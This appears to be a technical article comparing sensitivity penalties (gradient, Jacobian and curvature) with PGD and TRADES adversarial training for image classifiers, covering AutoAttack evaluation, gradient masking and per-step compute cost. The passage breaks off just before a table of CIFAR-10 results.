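# Sensitivity penalties versus PGD adversarial training: robust accuracy under AutoAttack and compute cost

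## What is being compared, and how is robustness measured?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "deer" or "truck". An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered to make the classifier get it wrong, with changes so small that a person would notice little or nothing. Researchers train networks to resist such images in two broad ways. In adversarial training, they attack each training image as it comes up and teach the network the correct label for the attacked version. With a sensitivity penalty, they leave the images unchanged and add a term to the training loss that grows when small changes in the input cause large changes in the output. Adversarial training is the standard method and needs a lot of computation. Penalties usually need less, and the question is how much robustness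 they give up in exchange.

CIFAR-10, for example, is a widely used dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attack size ε is the most that the attacker may change any one of these numbers. At ε = 8/255 (a fraction because software usually rescales the numbers to run from 0 to 1), the attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can raise or lower each of the other 3,071 numbers independently within the same limit. If δ is the whole set of changes, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value.

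A network with only ordinary training can lose all its accuracy under such an attack. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports results for a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classified correctly, was 84.19%. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly after an attack, was 0.00% when the attack could change each value by a single brightness level (ε = 1/255). A robust accuracy figure can be interpreted only alongside the name of the attack and its ε.

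### Training on attacked images

The form of adversarial training that serves as the yardstick comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They pose training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label and E is the average over the data. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss that an allowed change to one image can cause. The outer minimum is over the weights, so training looks for weights that keep the average of this worst-case loss low.

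Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For one CIFAR-10 image, the loop in their training runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε = 8 brightness levels of the image.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value, that is, how much the loss would rise if that value went up a little.
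3. Move every value by 2 levels in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters at this step, not its size.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, seven times in all.
6. Update the weights on the attacked image with its correct label, as if it were an ordinary training example.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))], where α is the step length and Π is the projection. An attack with K such steps is called PGD-K, so this one is PGD-7. The projection is needed because seven steps of 2 levels could move a value by 14 levels, and the limit is 8.

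Step 6 may not solve the original problem, because the worst change δ depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. They concede that the theorem's assumptions fail for their networks, because the networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. Gradient steps could still miss a rare point with a much higher loss.

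The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full length ε instead of many short ones. PGD training uses the extra steps because Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images at large ε overfitted to that narrow set of images and showed no robustness to PGD.

TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changes what the inner search is for. Zhang and colleagues split the errors under attack into two kinds: images that the network already gets wrong, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their loss has a term for each:

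L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The network's output on image x is f(x). The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The other term measures how far the prediction on an attacked image x′ can drift from the prediction on the clean one, regardless of the correct label. The search for x′ again uses PGD, but Zhang and colleagues start it from x plus a tiny amount of random noise, because at x′ = x the drift and its gradient are both zero and the search would not move.

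The weight β, written as 1/λ in the TRADES paper, controls how strongly the training objective favours robustness over clean accuracy. The paper illustrates the extremes with a toy problem in which the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes is right on every clean point and wrong on every attacked one, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time in both cases. The TRADES objective favours the stripe-following classifier as β shrinks and the constant one as β grows. The trade-off is less extreme on real data. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 (a small standard network), raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.53% to 44.68% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01%. Raising β to 5 brought robust accuracy to 50.64% and clean accuracy to 81.72%. A TRADES score therefore reflects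 the choice of β as well as the method.

### Penalising sensitivity

Sensitivity penalties dispense with the attack, at least in their pure form. The gradient penalty is the oldest. Its generic form is

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖

where ∇ₓL is the gradient from step 2 of the PGD loop, taken at the clean image, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun proposed a version in the early 1990s under the name double backpropagation: because the penalty itself contains a gradient, updating the weights means differentiating that gradient again. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried it as a defence against adversarial images, with the squared ℓ2 norm (the sum of the squared entries).

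The Jacobian penalty covers the sensitivity of every class score instead of the loss alone:

L(x, y) + λ · Σᵢⱼ (∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ)²

The sum runs over all class scores i and all input values j. A gradient penalty instead uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which contains the network's probabilities as factors. That gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, even if the raw scores still change sharply with the input. The Jacobian of the raw scores doesn't contain these factors, so a penalty on it still penalizes that sensitivity.

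The curvature penalty compares the loss gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance away:

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x + hz, y) − ∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

The direction z has length 1 and h is a small step. The curvature penalty is zero when the loss rises in a straight line, however steeply, so it encourages the loss to be linear rather than flat, as a gradient penalty would. The related local-linearity penalty grows with the gap between the actual loss at x + δ and the loss predicted by linear extrapolation from x.

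The attack determines which norm the gradient penalty should use. If the loss were exactly linear near the image, the worst ℓ∞ attack would move every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss would then rise by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. With three input values and slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the rise is 0.8ε. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the general rule, under which an attack limited in ℓ2 calls for the ℓ2 norm instead. Ross and Doshi-Velez departed from this rule by penalising the ℓ2 norm and testing against FGSM, an ℓ∞ attack. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, followed it, using a squared ℓ1 penalty against ℓ∞ attacks, and Rodríguez-Muñoz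 and colleagues use the plain ℓ1 norm with ε built into its weight. The mismatch may matter less than the theory suggests, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training with one norm also gave some protection against attacks in others.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the same linear argument to show that training on an equal mix of clean images and single-step attacked images amounts, for small enough ε, to adding a gradient penalty with weight ε/2. For larger ε, the two methods differ to the extent that the loss curves between the image and the edge of the region the attacker can reach. PGD training samples that region, while a gradient penalty uses only the slope at its centre. Much of the disagreement over penalties is about whether a real network's loss is close enough to linear, over 4 or 8 brightness levels, for that slope to predict the loss across the region.

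### Why the choice of attack matters

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial image exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, which is generally intractable to compute. Stronger attacks can tighten this bound. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

A drop of that size is benign, but gradient masking is a serious failure: the network looks robust because the attack can't use its gradients to find adversarial images that still exist nearby. This is a greater concern for penalties than for PGD training, because a penalty directly reduces the gradients that most attacks follow. A network can satisfy a gradient penalty by being robust, with a loss that stays flat over the whole region within ε. But it could also have a loss that is flat at the training image and climbs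 steeply just beyond it, or a gradient that has vanished because the network has become extremely confident. In the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban (2020) discusses defences that minimise gradients during training alongside those that have no useful gradients, and warns that withholding gradient information does not stop an attacker.

An extremely confident network can make a gradient attack fail without being robust. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 leaves every decision the same, but the probability of the winning class goes to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in nearly this state. Its robust accuracy was 79.67%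 under a gradient attack on cross-entropy but 40.22% under a wider set of attacks. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work much better. Ross and Doshi-Velez had seen the same effect in defensive distillation, an earlier defence that trains a network on the softened outputs of another. FGSM often failed against their distilled networks because the gradients were zero, which left the images unchanged. Images made by attacking a different network readily fooled the distilled ones.

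Masking was common in published work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They judged that PGD training did not rely on it. They also list warning signs that any evaluation can check:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack;
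- an attack without access to gradients does better than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on ε fails to reach 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger ε does not bring more success.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes a further check, that more attack steps should bring more success.

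Small gradients alone are not a sign of gradient masking, though. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the image in two publicly available Swin Transformers of the same size, and got about 3,892 for the ordinary one and 37 for the adversarially trained one. Since real robustness and masking both come with small gradients, telling them apart requires attacks that do not depend on the size of the gradient, or on gradients at all.

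### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built for this purpose, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune.

- **APGD on cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step length. It starts with steps of 2ε, checks its progress at set points, and halves the step and returns to the best image so far if too few recent steps have raised the loss. It runs for 100 steps.
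- **Targeted APGD on the DLR loss.** The difference-of-logits-ratio loss takes the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its strongest rival, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so extreme confidence no longer hides the gradient. The targeted version adapts the ratio to aim at one wrong class at a time, and tries nine of them.
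- **Targeted FAB.** Instead of raising a loss within ε, this attack looks for the smallest change that crosses into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes.
- **Square Attack.** This one uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and sees only the network's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein's tests on 49 models show why they combined different attacks. On its worst model, APGD on cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the strongest attack did. This gap reached 70 points for Square and 59 for FAB, but never exceeded 12 for the targeted DLR attack. For 48 of the 49 models, the full set gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper, and for 13 the difference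 exceeded 10 points.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a model on which Square Attack did far better than the three gradient-based attacks. Giving Square 30 random restarts instead of one lowered the model's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks. For a penalty method, an AutoAttack evaluation that triggers no warning is good evidence of robustness, but an attack designed for that method would provide better evidence.

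RobustBench is a public leaderboard, run by Croce and colleagues, that is based on AutoAttack. Its settings of ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ε = 4/255 for ImageNet have become standard. Some CIFAR-10 papers use 0.031, which is slightly below 8/255. The leaderboard excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, that have random components, or that run an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard attack evaluates them reliably. These rules do not exclude networks trained with a sensitivity penalty, whose gradients are small but not zero.

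*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors pick out nearly all of the attacked images. This is a fair objection to using the scores to predict security in deployment. It matters less when comparing two training methods, as long as both are tested with the same attack at the same ε.

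### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Comparing robust accuracies from different papers rarely isolates the effect of the training method. Architecture is the most obvious confounder. Among the adversarially trained ImageNet models that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list, a ResNet-50 scores 34.96% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and a base-size Swin Transformer scores 56.16%, a wider gap than most between training methods. Extra training images also give a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy, so Croce and colleagues mark every RobustBench entry that used them. The strongest forms of PGD training also include additions such as early stopping and weight averaging, so a penalty tested without them is at a disadvantage.

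The number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the starting point should match as well. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started both of their ImageNet runs from the same publicly available network and used the same 100-epoch recipe for both. The recipe came from earlier work on adversarial training, so if it favoured either method, it probably favoured that one. Each step of PGD training takes more compute than a step with a gradient penalty, so runs with equal epochs use different amounts of compute. Matching epochs shows which method ends up more robust, but the runs need equal compute to show which method makes better use of it.

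The ε used in training should also match the ε used in the test. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained for ε = 4/255 but also tested at 1/255 and 2/255. They note that adversarial training might have led by more at these smaller values if they had trained it for those values.

Tuning is the hardest condition to verify, and it can decide the result. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and reported 0% robust accuracy under PGD-20, against 56.61% for TRADES. But the penalised network had a clean accuracy of 95.34%, almost the same as the 95.29% of their undefended network. A penalty strong enough to change how a network responds to its input would almost certainly have lowered clean accuracy. The penalty's weight was most likely far too small, in which case the 0% is weak evidence about what gradient penalties can do. TRADES is also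 sensitive to its weight, and the same architecture scored 49.14% at β = 1 instead of 6.

Even when everything else matches, a lead of 0.3 points in robust accuracy between two single runs could be chance. Zhang and colleagues reported spreads of up to 0.3 points in their experiments with β of 1 or more.

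## What does one training step of each method cost?

Network passes are a convenient unit for measuring training compute. A forward pass turns a batch of images into class scores, and a backward pass turns the loss into gradients. An ordinary training step takes 2 passes, one forward to get the loss and one backward to get its gradient with respect to the weights. This count excludes operations such as taking the sign of a gradient, which require almost no compute compared with a pass through a large network.

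Each step of a PGD attack takes one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update on the resulting adversarial image takes one more of each. Training with a K-step attack (PGD-K) therefore takes 2(K + 1) passes per update, or 4 for a one-step attack, 8 for PGD-3 and 22 for PGD-10.

TRADES takes slightly more compute, because its loss depends on the predictions for both the clean and the attacked image. The K-step attack takes 2K passes, and the update takes a forward and a backward pass on each of the two images, for a total of 2K + 4, or 24 passes when K = 10. This count follows from the form of the loss and assumes that the code stores the clean prediction. Code that recomputes it at every attack step needs up to K more forward passes.

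### Double backpropagation

The expensive part of a gradient penalty is its own gradient. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Getting g takes one forward and one backward pass. To reduce the penalty, training must also find out how each entry of g would change if each weight changed. For a penalty of ½‖g‖², the gradient with respect to the weights θ is

∇θ ½‖g‖² = Σⱼ gⱼ · ∂gⱼ/∂θ

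The terms ∂gⱼ/∂θ are second derivatives, taken once with respect to the image and once with respect to the weights. For example, in a network with a single weight w and loss (wx − y)², the input gradient is 2w(wx − y), and training has to differentiate this again with respect to w. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, the full set of second derivatives would have about 34 billion entries. Double backpropagation avoids building this set by recording the operations of the first backward pass and then backpropagating through them, which gives the weighted sum directly.

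Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count 5 passes for a training step with an exact gradient penalty, without breaking the number down. One breakdown that gives 5 is:

- one forward pass to get the loss;
- one backward pass to the image to get g;
- one backward pass to get the weight gradient of the ordinary loss;
- two passes to get the weight gradient of the penalty, one back through the recorded backward pass and one back through the forward pass that it depends on.

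Code that adds the penalty to the loss before differentiating can share one of these passes and needs only 4 passes. The choice between 4 and 5 is partly convention, but 5 fits the measured times better.

### Replacing the second derivative with a finite difference

Finlay and Oberman, in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid double backpropagation by measuring the slope of the loss instead of differentiating it. Their method works as follows:

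1. Compute the gradient g at the clean image and divide it by its length, which gives the direction d in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Detach d, meaning that the software treats it as a constant from then on.
3. Evaluate the loss at x + hd, a short distance h along that direction.
4. Add the penalty ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)² to the training loss, where ℓ is the ordinary loss, and update the weights by normal backpropagation.

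Suppose an image has three values, and the loss has slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 with respect to them. The gradient has length 0.548. With their setting of h = 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.00548 along d, the unit vector in the gradient's direction. Dividing this rise by h and squaring the result gives 0.30, the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient.

Detaching d doesn't change the penalty's gradient when h is small, even though d depends on the weights, because a small turn away from the steepest direction leaves the slope unchanged to first order. Against ℓ∞ attacks, Finlay and Oberman use d = sign(g)/√N instead, where N is the number of input values. The penalty then approximates the squared ℓ1 norm divided by N, and the penalty's coefficient can absorb the factor 1/N.

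The finite difference also captures some of the loss's curvature between x and x + hd. Finlay and Oberman consider this an advantage, because a robust network needs a loss that is close to linear as well as flat. But the step is small: if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ version with h = 0.01 changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.05 brightness levels, while an attacker at ε = 8/255 can change it by up to 8.

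Finlay and Oberman's version takes 5 passes: a forward and a backward pass to find d, a forward pass at x + hd, and a backward pass through each of the two forward passes. The exact penalty also takes 5, yet they found their version about 10% faster on networks sized for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. The gain must come from using only ordinary passes, for which software and hardware are highly optimised.

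### Curvature and Jacobian penalties

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) introduced CURE, the best-known curvature penalty. CURE compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away. Doing this in many random directions would take a lot of computation, so CURE uses a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1, because earlier work had found that the loss curves strongly in the gradient's direction.

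"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" counts 2 backward passes for the CURE penalty, against around 10 for a strong attack. That count covers computing the penalty but not differentiating it with respect to the weights, which needs double backpropagation at both the clean and the perturbed image. A full CURE step takes about 9 passes under the convention that gives 5 for a gradient penalty, or 7 if the code treats the gradient at the clean image as a constant. CURE therefore needs much less compute per step than PGD-10 but no less than PGD-3.

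An exact Jacobian penalty is more expensive still, because it needs a separate backward pass for every class. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it from random projections instead. They draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, take the weighted sum v · f(x) of the class scores, and find the gradient of that single number with respect to the image. The squared length of this gradient, multiplied by the number of classes C, equals the sum of squares of the whole Jacobian on average:

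‖J‖² = C · E‖vJ‖²

An estimate from a single random projection can be far off for one image, but the errors largely cancel across a batch. With batches of 100 MNIST images, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy or Jacobian norm between one projection and the exact calculation. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already reported that using a random projection did not reduce accuracy when training on a small set of MNIST images.

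If passes are counted as for a gradient penalty, one projection takes 5 and each further projection adds 3. The exact version would take about 32 passes for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 3,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues found that training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small network on MNIST, and about 2 times as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both are below the 2.5 times expected from the pass count. Fixed overhead such as loading data probably explains part of the difference, since it takes up a larger share of the time when the network is small.

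| Training method | Passes per update | Relative to ordinary training | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | Published |
| Single-step adversarial | 4 | 2 | Derived from 2(K + 1) |
| Exact gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 | Published total |
| Finite-difference gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 | Derived from the algorithm |
| Jacobian penalty, one projection | 5 | 2.5 | Derived from the algorithm |
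| PGD-3 | 8 | 4 | Published |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | 7 to 9 | 3.5 to 4.5 | Derived from the algorithm |
| PGD-10 | 22 | 11 | Derived from 2(K + 1) |
| TRADES, ten attack steps | 24 | 12 | Derived from the loss |

### Do measured times agree?

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who published the counts of 2, 5 and 8, also timed the three methods on a base-size Swin Transformer (Swin-B). They used one set of eight V100 GPUs and averaged three runs per method.

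| Training method | Passes | Seconds per batch | Ratio predicted by passes | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact gradient penalty | 5 | 1.848 | 2.5 | 2.47 |
| PGD-3 | 8 | 2.943 | 4 | 3.93 |

The agreement is close. The penalty took 37% less time per batch than PGD-3. At these timings, 100 epochs of ImageNet in batches of 512 would take about 5.4 days with the penalty and 8.5 days with PGD-3.

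Some of that saving may depend on how the attack was coded. In a typical layer, a forward pass takes one large matrix multiplication. A full backward pass takes two, one for the gradient passed to the layer below and one for the gradient of the layer's weights. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients. An ordinary training step therefore takes 3 multiplications per layer, an exact gradient penalty takes 6 and PGD-3 takes 9, so efficient PGD-3 code should take about 3 times as long as ordinary training. The measured ratio of 3.93 suggests that the attack steps here computed weight gradients and discarded them. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 runs, by contrast, training with a seven-step attack took between 5 and 6 times as long as ordinary training, close to the 5.7 expected from counting multiplications and well below the 8 expected from counting passes. If PGD-3 had taken exactly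 3 times as long as ordinary training on Swin-B, the penalty at its measured speed would have saved about 18%. More efficient code for the penalty could increase that saving.

A later measurement is less favourable to penalties. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found that training with a gradient penalty was about 4 times slower than standard training, using a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 (a standard vision transformer) on an A100 GPU. They penalised the squared gradient of the correct class's log-probability, which is the ordinary gradient penalty because the cross-entropy loss is the negative of that log-probability. The penalty was one of several methods they compared for keeping small input changes from altering attribution maps, which show which pixels contributed most to a prediction.

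The figures of 2.5 and 4 differ most likely because the two studies timed different things. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed a batch, while Mehrpanah and colleagues plotted the time for whole training runs and stopped each run when its training loss reached a threshold. A penalty that makes the loss fall more slowly would then add steps as well as making each step slower. Mehrpanah and colleagues also describe sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, as about 4 times slower, though each step should take only twice as long because it uses two forward and two backward passes.

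The time per step may also differ. Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference runs on CIFAR-10 took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. Their 50% speed gain suggests that exact double backpropagation takes 50% longer than finite differences, which would be about 3.75 times as long as ordinary training. The ratio of 2.47 is therefore good evidence for Swin-B on that hardware but not a general constant. Where the true ratio is close to 4, an exact gradient penalty takes as long per step as PGD-3.

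### Memory, precision and fast attention code

Pass counts also don't measure memory use. Ordinary training has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. PGD training needs little more memory, because each attack step can discard its results before the next begins. Double backpropagation also has to store the results of the first backward pass, which can roughly double peak memory use. If a batch then no longer fits on the GPU, it has to be split, which slows training further. Memory does not seem to have been a problem for Swin-B, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used slightly larger batches for the penalty (532 images) than for PGD-3 (512).

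They measured these times without mixed precision, the common practice of storing many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 to save time and memory. It is unclear whether the ratio of 2.47 would hold with mixed precision. Gradient penalties can involve numbers too small for the usual 16-bit format. The input gradients of their penalised Swin-B include entries down to about 10⁻⁹, but the smallest positive number in that format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding can also distort finite differences. Between 1 and 2, numbers in that format are about 0.001 apart, so rounding alone could change the rise of 0.00548 in the earlier example by nearly a fifth. Keeping the sensitive parts in 32 bits avoids these errors but gives up some of the speed.

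Double backpropagation also runs into a software problem on transformers. Much of their speed now comes from fused code, which combines several operations into one hand-written routine. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which computes attention, the step in which each image patch draws information from the others. It works in small tiles and never stores the full table of patch-to-patch weights. A routine like this comes with a hand-written backward pass, and double backpropagation works only if someone has also written the derivative of that pass. In *RuntimeError*, a thread on the PyTorch user forum, a programmer computing second derivatives of a GPT model reports an error that this derivative "is not implemented".

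The lack of software support for double backpropagation has affected large training runs. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) describes a video generator trained against a second network. The researchers wanted to penalise the second network's input gradient, but FlashAttention, gradient checkpointing (which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results), and PyTorch's system for splitting a model across GPUs did not support double backpropagation at the time. They instead penalised the difference between the network's outputs on an image and on a perturbed copy, an approach close to Finlay and Oberman's.

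Smaller models can use plain attention, which supports second derivatives but lacks FlashAttention's savings. A PyTorch tutorial shows how to switch between FlashAttention, another memory-efficient version and plain attention. In *GradMem* (2026), a language-model project that also needs double backpropagation, a custom implementation reduced the backward time for sequences of 1,024 tokens from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to 30 GB, but plain attention remained the most practical choice for shorter sequences. A ViT-B/16 cuts a standard ImageNet image into only 196 patches, so ordinary image classifiers probably lose little by using plain attention.

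*FlashBoB* (2026) starts to remove this limitation with an exact second derivative for attention that keeps FlashAttention's tiling and adds little overhead to the first backward pass. Its main benefit is for long sequences, so it would help most with high-resolution images.

### Epochs and tuning runs

The number of training steps can affect total compute more than the compute per step. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cut a full run from 300 epochs to 100, or from roughly three weeks to one, by starting from a pretrained network. That threefold saving is larger than the difference between the penalty and PGD-3. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise fine-tuned a pretrained network for 20 epochs and compared this with adversarial training from scratch. Much of the efficiency they claim for CURE comes from the shorter schedule, and adversarial training can start from a pretrained network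 too.

Tuning a sensitivity penalty adds full training runs. For Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues halved the learning rate of the adversarial recipe and raised its warm-up rate tenfold. They report that too high a learning rate at the start caused performance to collapse. They weighted the loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 1.2 on Swin-B, but both by 0.5 on a ResNet-50, so a good setting for one network may not carry over to another. PGD training also has its own settings, but ε fixes the most important one in advance.

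Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SORA* that many fast forms of adversarial training also hide the large amount of tuning they need. They searched for better settings on a difficult medical dataset, but found none for the older fast methods that worked well on both that dataset and CIFAR-10.

At the Swin-B timings, one extra full run cancels the penalty's time advantage. Two full runs with the penalty take 3.70 seconds for each batch in the schedule, compared with 2.94 for one run of PGD-3. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used shorter trials to test other penalty weights, fine-tuning their finished model for 30 epochs at a time, but two such trials still use up the time that the penalty saved.

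## How close did gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties come in their authors' own tests?

Four papers that first appeared between 2017 and 2019 each reported that a sensitivity penalty came close to adversarial training or did better. Two did not use PGD training as a baseline. In the other two, PGD training was ahead by 4 to 13 percentage points at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Early tests without PGD training

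Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks with a gradient penalty on MNIST (digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They compared the penalty with defensive distillation and with adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. They measured accuracy only under one-step attacks.

The penalised networks did well on adversarial images made by attacking other networks, and generally beat the adversarially trained network once the changes were larger than those it had trained on. But Ross and Doshi-Velez describe the penalised networks as vulnerable to attacks that used the networks' own gradients, as PGD and most of AutoAttack do. Their conclusion that the penalty increases robustness "as much or more than adversarial training" therefore holds mainly for images transferred from other networks.

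In a pilot study, they also asked 11 people what the altered digits looked like. For the penalised network, 16.4% of the altered MNIST digits looked most like the digit the attacker was aiming for, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. So some successful attacks had changed which digit people saw. But the MNIST attack could change a few pixels by large amounts, so this doesn't justify discounting failures at small ε.

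The penalty needed less computation than even this single-step baseline. Compared with ordinary training, each batch took slightly more than twice as long with the penalty and nearly three times as long with adversarial training, which needed passes on both the clean and the attacked images.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, tested a Jacobian penalty on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They added it in a second phase, after ordinary training had finished, because using it from the start lowered clean accuracy. Their argument assumes that the class scores change linearly near the image. The smallest change that alters the decision then has an ℓ2 length d of at least

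d ≥ (score of the correct class − score of its closest rival) / (√2 · ‖J‖)

where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives in the Jacobian. With a score gap of 4 and ‖J‖ = 2, no change shorter than 1.41 can succeed. Halving ‖J‖ doubles that distance, provided the gap stays the same. Shrinking all the scores together would achieve nothing, because the gap would shrink in proportion. The cross-entropy part of the loss works against this by rewarding a large gap.

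They tested with FGSM, JSMA (the few-pixel attack from the MNIST pilot study) and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. For DeepFool, they reported the average ℓ2 length of that change as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 length. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.21% for the undefended network, 1.43% with a gradient penalty and 3.42% with the Jacobian penalty. The Jacobian penalty left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 89.16% compared with 88.79% for the undefended network.

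Adversarial training scored only 1.23%, so the Jacobian penalty beat a baseline that had gained almost nothing. In one set of MNIST tests, Jakubovitz and Giryes used DeepFool to attack half of the images in each training batch, and the resulting network was less robust than the undefended one. DeepFool stops once an image crosses the decision boundary, so training on its images probably moves the boundary very little. PGD training searches for the highest loss within ε and is a much stronger baseline. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 tests, it increased the average ℓ2 change needed to fool a network about sixfold, from 0.12 to 0.74. The contrast with Jakubovitz and Giryes's results is large enough to matter, even though the two papers used different networks and attacks.

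### A gradient penalty against PGD training

Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNeXt-34 on CIFAR-10 with a squared ℓ1 gradient penalty, and trained the same network with PGD-7 as their baseline. They computed the penalty with finite differences. They tested on 1,000 images with four attacks: PGD, Carlini–Wagner, Boundary and LogBarrier. Carlini–Wagner searches for a small change that makes the network score a wrong class above the correct one. Boundary and LogBarrier use information about the decision boundary, and Boundary needs no gradients. For each image, Finlay and Oberman kept the smallest change that any attack found.

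With λ = 1, the penalty gave a clean error of 9.02% and an error of 58.69% at ε = 8/255, after 5.15 hours of training. PGD training at 8/255 gave errors of 16.33% and 46.02% after 12.10 hours. Converted to accuracies, their ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 were:

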